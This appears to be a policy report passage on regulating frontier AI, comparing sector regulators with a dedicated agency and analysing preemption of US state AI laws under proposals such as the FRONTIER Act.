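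Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators ("AI & Antitrust", November 2026). Their caution makes sense, because companies could use a broad exemption to divide up the market. But guidance only covers what the government will prosecute, so it does not protect companies from lawsuits by private citizens, such as the September case. The Defense Production Act already offers a middle option. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A similar clause for frontier AI could cover meetings on named topics such as jailbreaks, stolen weights and test methods, with officials present and minutes kept.

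### Where voluntary standards work

Other industries suggest that self-regulation depends heavily on the consequences companies face for poor performance. American chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, with no real penalties for members that fell short. King and Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that its members cut their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it. The nuclear industry did much better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it founded after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects every American plant and ranks the plants in front of the companies' chief executives. Its members also know that a federal regulator can close a plant, and that one operator's accident could put them all out of business.

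As with nuclear operators, a disaster at one frontier developer would hurt the rest, but frontier developers lack the regulator that nuclear operators have. With one in place, they could do many things better than any agency. They can invent tests, because they see new abilities first. They can warn each other about a jailbreak within hours, and members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They can also try out a practice before anyone makes it compulsory. Safety frameworks began this way, and the work of the auditors that the six companies hire this month will be the first real trial of the Accord's audits. Congress could learn a lot from that trial about cost, access and the time an audit takes, provided the companies publish what the auditors found.

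## Sector regulators, a dedicated agency and the states

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, and several governments think it doesn't need one. They would have the agencies that already oversee medicines, banks and aircraft each handle AI in their own field. This works well for a faulty medical product, but existing agencies have hardly any authority over a general-purpose model itself, so the approach works badly for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

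### The sector approach and where it stands

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page list of legislative recommendations, in which it opposed a new rulemaking body for AI and favoured existing agencies and industry-led standards. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) explains that in healthcare this means relying on bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The list gives very little space to frontier risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the White House simply asks the appropriate agencies to understand and plan for national security concerns. Less than three months later the administration used export controls to take a model offline, so even the leading advocate of the sector approach has found it insufficient.

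Britain made a fuller case in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies," the government promised. Regulators would instead apply five general principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to the uses of AI in their own fields. The white paper argued that a chatbot sorting customer queries for a clothing shop needs much lighter rules than similar software used in medical diagnosis.

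The principles had no statutory force. In 2024 a new Labour government promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it hasn't done so. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026). On 30 November Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks ("We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). International agreement would be valuable, but it's a poor reason to delay a bill, because somebody in Britain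 would still need the legal power to carry out any independent checks that countries agreed to.

Australia considered stricter rules before moving towards the sector approach. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. It dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise on gaps.

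Japan has a dedicated AI statute, but it imposes very few binding duties. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The government can investigate harmful uses, issue guidance and expect companies to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines. Ministries continue to enforce existing laws.

### A faulty medical product

Advocates of the sector approach argue that existing regulators can recognize harm in their fields and already have inspectors, legal powers and experience in court. They can also judge a use of AI in context, which a regulator of models can't easily do.

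A new AI agency would need years to learn what the FDA knows about regulating medical software, and would probably still do it less well. Suppose a company builds software on a general-purpose model to recommend insulin doses, and an update makes it confuse two units of measurement. Because the company sells the software for a medical purpose, the FDA can examine it before any patient uses it. Its reviewers know how dangerous a tenfold overdose is and what evidence to ask for. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, and five working days if the problem needs urgent action. The FDA can order a recall if the company won't start one.

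Even FDA oversight has two weak points. The agency's quality rules generally bind the maker of a finished device and not its component suppliers, so the FDA would have to regulate the model's developer indirectly, through the company that built the insulin software. It could require that company to test each new version of the model before switching to it, which would probably be enough. But an ordinary chatbot that a patient asks about insulin may fall outside the FDA's authority altogether, because its developer doesn't sell it for that purpose.

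The same faulty update might also affect products that the FDA never sees. If ten regulators each receive two reports of unit errors a month, each may dismiss them as noise. An office that received all 20 would be much more likely to suspect the model.

### A biological weapon, stage by stage

Suppose a model can guide someone with modest training through making a dangerous virus, and no frontier law exists. The table traces the danger from the model's developer to the attack.

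| Stage | Who could act in the US | Power | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests the model | CAISI | Can test only if the developer agrees | What the developer shares |
| Developer releases it | Commerce Department | Export controls, on uncertain legal grounds | Its own tests or a tip |
| User asks for help | FBI | Can investigate a suspected crime | A tip, if the developer sends one |
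| User orders DNA | The supplier | Can refuse the order | The order, but not the conversation |
| User grows the virus | Health or agriculture officials | Can inspect registered laboratories | Little about an unregistered one |
| User releases the virus | FBI and health agencies | Can make arrests and contain the outbreak | The first patients |

The FDA employs many of the government's best biologists, but it isn't in the table because a general-purpose chatbot isn't a medical product. The rules on dangerous pathogens govern possession, so they apply to laboratories that keep pathogens but not to companies that develop AI models. Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or knowingly help someone do so. A developer probably hasn't broken that law if it merely suspects that one of its millions of users might try to build such a weapon.

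Britain has much the same gap. Police and safety inspectors can visit laboratories that hold listed pathogens, and the medicines regulator can examine a vaccine. UK AISI is the body most able to tell whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, but it has no legal power to demand access to it.

Congress should require DNA suppliers to screen every order and customer, which could stop an attacker whichever AI model had helped. Supporters of the sector approach could argue for relying on physical checks like this one, but screening isn't reliable enough to be the only defence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and found that many of the new versions got past commercial screening software. Even after the companies patched the software, it missed about 3 per cent of the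 versions most likely to work. Cyberattacks and escaped models also have no equivalent checkpoint, since neither involves a delivery that somebody can refuse.

The first two rows matter most because they cover the stages when the fewest people have the model and problems are easiest to fix. At those stages, the government depends on a company's consent or on a law written for exports. Better sector regulators wouldn't change this, because their mandates begin only once somebody uses the model for a particular purpose.

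### Which agency should supervise the models

CAISI is the obvious candidate, since it already tests frontier models and has agreements with their developers. But companies share information with it partly because it can't punish them, and they might become more guarded if it could. The draft Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it power over licensing and audits, which Bullock describes as a "quasi-regulatory" role. The FRONTIER Act instead gives rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That seems better, because CAISI could focus on measurement while another office decided what to do with the results.

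Commerce has long experience of writing complicated rules, and Bullock thinks no state agency can match it. But Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because it runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation. An AI regulator inside Commerce should at least have no responsibility for promoting sales.

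Senators Hawley and Blumenthal prefer the Energy Department, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports. The department's national laboratories have supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with clearance to work on weapons, which makes it a stronger choice than Commerce for testing chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It is less obviously suited to judging a company's internal controls or writing rules for auditors. It also partners with the leading AI companies in its own scientific work, so choosing it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

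In the European Union, the Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products built on them. Medical device specialists therefore still oversee a hospital device that uses AI. The AI Office is part of the Commission and so isn't independent of politics, but a panel of outside scientists can formally alert it to a model that may pose a systemic risk. An American regulator could benefit from a similar panel, because officials would find it harder to ignore a danger once a formal warning was on file.

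The lightest alternative is a hub that would test models, pool incident reports and lend specialists to sector regulators, who would keep all the legal powers. This would solve the problem of the ten regulators with two reports each, but it would do nothing about the virus, because the hub would have nobody to pass its findings to.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards for each level, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories. They would have six months to publish the levels. This draws on the right people, but the agencies will disagree. A health agency may want a model on the market because it speeds up drug discovery, while an intelligence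 agency wants it withheld. A statute would have to name the official who decides, which would make the hub a regulator.

The European division of labour is the best of these designs for a national law. One body would supervise frontier models and their developers, and sector regulators would supervise uses. Their responsibilities will sometimes overlap, but a duty to share incident reports with each other would deal with most of these cases.

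### Expertise, capture and independence

No agency has all the expertise it would need. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that simply funding CAISI to run the tests wouldn't work, because nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. That is true of safety in general but less true of particular dangers, since UK AISI's Zero Energy range clearly separated two generations of OpenAI models. A regulator with a right of access would also collect the data needed to develop better tests. Outside groups now have to negotiate for that data.

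Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a real risk with a dedicated AI regulator. Sector regulators face this risk too, even in aviation, which advocates of the sector approach like to cite. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A dedicated AI agency might be even more exposed, because it would supervise about five companies, which would also be the main source of its data and the most likely next employers of its staff. An agency responsible for hundreds of firms can more easily risk a dispute with one of them.

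Independence from ministers is a separate problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but wouldn't need their agreement. The Great American AI Act draft would also have had the Secretary choose CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock wrote in July that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. A Secretary with those views could appoint a like-minded official and leave the law unenforced, while one with the opposite views, or a grudge, could shut down a model over the objections of the government's experts.

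The United States has traditionally protected regulators from political pressure by setting them up as commissions whose members serve fixed terms. That protection has weakened, because President Trump fired members of several commissions in 2025 and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the litigation continued. In Britain too, ministers who wanted faster economic growth pushed out the chair of the competition authority in January 2025 and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

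Publishing reasons for decisions may protect an agency better than its legal form does. Congress could require the regulator's technical staff to put their assessment in writing before any decision to restrict a model, and require the Secretary to publish reasons for departing from it. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who never publishes any can skip the assessment. Congress could remove that condition with a small change to the text. Requiring reasons when the Secretary rejects advice to act would also be useful, because a decision to do nothing leaves no order to challenge.

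### Building capacity before a crisis

Bullock argues that Congress should start setting up a federal regulator now, even if current models aren't very dangerous, because an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few days or even months. Within ten years, and possibly within two, AI may create national security problems that require serious intervention, and only the federal government would have the resources and constitutional authority to deal with them. Bullock adds that even a weak regime would be worth having, because a later administration that took the danger seriously could use the regime's legal powers.

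An agency created too early might learn the wrong things. A regulator designed in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots that gave dangerous answers, and would have been poorly prepared for hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems. Even so, engineers who had spent three years testing chatbots would have found agents easier to understand than people starting from nothing. The stronger objection seems to be that the agency might write unnecessary rules to justify its existence. That is a reason to give it testers and rights of access early, and to make it earn broader powers.

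The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Crossan and colleagues point out that the White House, in its own recommendations, asks national security agencies to develop the technical capacity to understand frontier models. If the government will employ the experts anyway, it only has to decide whether they should work under a published law or advise officials who improvise.

### How preemption works

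In a federation, the national and state legislatures can both pass laws on the same subject, so the constitution needs a rule for conflicts. In the United States, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also close a whole subject to the states. Lawyers call both preemption. Australia's constitution has a similar rule for state laws inconsistent with national ones. A national law can set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it can bar states from exceeding its requirements.

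A president can't preempt state law by ordering it. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a judge would still have to find that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The administration has therefore looked to Congress for preemption.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations | Regulate AI development, restrict AI for otherwise lawful activities, or hold developers liable for others' crimes | Not specified |
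| Great American AI Act draft | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Impose new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | No end date |
| Trahan's November revision | Go below the federal floor | – |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Go below the federal floor | – |

The White House version is the broadest, and CSET suspects that the administration would like Congress to bar the states from regulating those areas and then leave them unregulated at the federal level too.

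The Great American AI Act draft was broader than its exemptions for general laws and "post-deployment activities" suggest, because it defined development as almost everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not only at how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from state regulation. A state ban on selling models trained in a particular way would probably be struck down for the same reason.

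Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced child-safety rules for chatbots that a company could meet only by retraining its model. Those are large losses for a federal law about catastrophes. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the sponsors said they wanted to move frontier rules to the federal level and let state attorneys general enforce them. A much narrower preemption clause could have achieved that.

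### The narrower bar and its flaws

The sponsors largely accepted this criticism. The FRONTIER Act's bar covers only three subjects, and the Act expressly preserves general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and states' purchasing rules. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, Capitol Releases reports.

The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it was in force before the federal law. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets, but courts may give a summary little weight against the text. Deleting "new" would remove the ambiguity.

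The bar on state incident-reporting requirements also covers more models than the federal duty that would replace them. Suppose thieves steal the weights of an advanced model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the developer wouldn't have to tell the federal government, because the model is below the 10²⁶ threshold. California couldn't require a report either, because the bar applies to security incidents involving any "AI model". Congress should preempt state law only for the models and companies that the federal law covers.

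States could still help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opts in would receive audit reports and could sue a developer for breaking the rules. But the state couldn't sue over a violation while a federal case about it was pending, and if a federal case came later, the state's case would be suspended. This sensibly protects companies from being punished twice for one offence, but it would also let a federal official who wanted to help a company block the state by filing a weak case and leaving it pending. A deadline for the federal case would prevent that.

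### One national rule or stricter state laws

Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the usual argument that consistent standards reduce fragmentation and help innovation. For frontier developers, the cost of filing similar reports in several places is a weak reason for a single framework. If all 50 states required their own annual report and each cost $200,000 to prepare, the total would be $10 million a year, or 0.02% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion.

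Conflicting state rules are a much better argument for national rules. A developer can't sensibly train one model for California and another for Texas. If one state required a six-month wait before release, the whole country would probably wait, including people who can't vote in that state. One state could also require a developer to publish a test result that another state requires it to keep secret. State officials also generally can't see the classified evidence that decisions about weapons may depend on.

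The first argument for the states is that they have passed three frontier laws while Congress has passed none. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling", and called preemption a "generational mistake". He is partly concerned about future state laws. Bullock also considers this the most important objection, because the present state laws were meant as foundations, and states may be ready to pass much stronger ones between 2027 and 2029. A federal law that stopped them could keep 2026 standards in place for years.

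Opposition to preemption also crosses party lines. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions a November 2025 letter in which 36 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to block state AI laws. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", and he then unseated a sitting senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Celeste Maloy, also a Utah Republican, sponsors the SAFE AI Act. She said in the release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". In September, ARI (2026) and groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies also asked Senate leaders for a floor rather than a ceiling.

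A federal floor doesn't solve the problem of conflicting state rules, so whether states may go beyond it should depend on the duty. States can add whistleblower protections or demand fuller public reports without forcing anyone to build a different model. The federal government should decide whether a model may be released, because one state's decision would affect everyone. The FRONTIER Act comes close to reversing this division. It would bar state transparency rules but wouldn't clearly bar a state from ordering a developer to install a particular safeguard. It would, however, stop states from making outside approval a condition of release.

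### When state law ends before federal rules begin

Preemption can also leave a period with neither set of rules. The FRONTIER Act's bar has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply from the day the president signed the bill. Suppose that happened on 1 March 2027 and officials met every deadline:

- On 1 March 2027, the states could no longer enforce their frontier laws.
- By 28 August 2027, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers.
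- On 1 March 2028, the first federal safety frameworks would be due.
- In late February 2029, the largest developers would first have to hire a verifier, if the Under Secretary licensed one six months after issuing the rules.

For a year, no American law would require a company to have a safety framework. Developers could ignore or weaken the frameworks they had published under SB 53 without breaking the law. Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, would never start. The federal duty to report incidents might apply immediately, but there would not yet be an Under Secretary to receive the reports.

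The gap could easily be longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's federal blueprint as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", because its main duties rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act partly depends on such methods too, and agencies often miss rulemaking deadlines. The advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar complaint about the June draft, in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. That draft would also have ended both the bar on state laws and CAISI's authority after three years. If CAISI had needed 18 months to get its rules working, they would have operated for only half the time that state laws were barred.

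ARI would let states keep their full authority until Congress has both enacted and implemented a strong federal framework. A statute could make this transition one duty at a time. California's reporting rule would lapse when the federal reporting office opened, and Illinois's audit rule would lapse when federal audits began. An official would have to certify each step, and a state should be able to sue if the official certifies it too early. The state rule should also take effect again if Congress lets the federal one expire.
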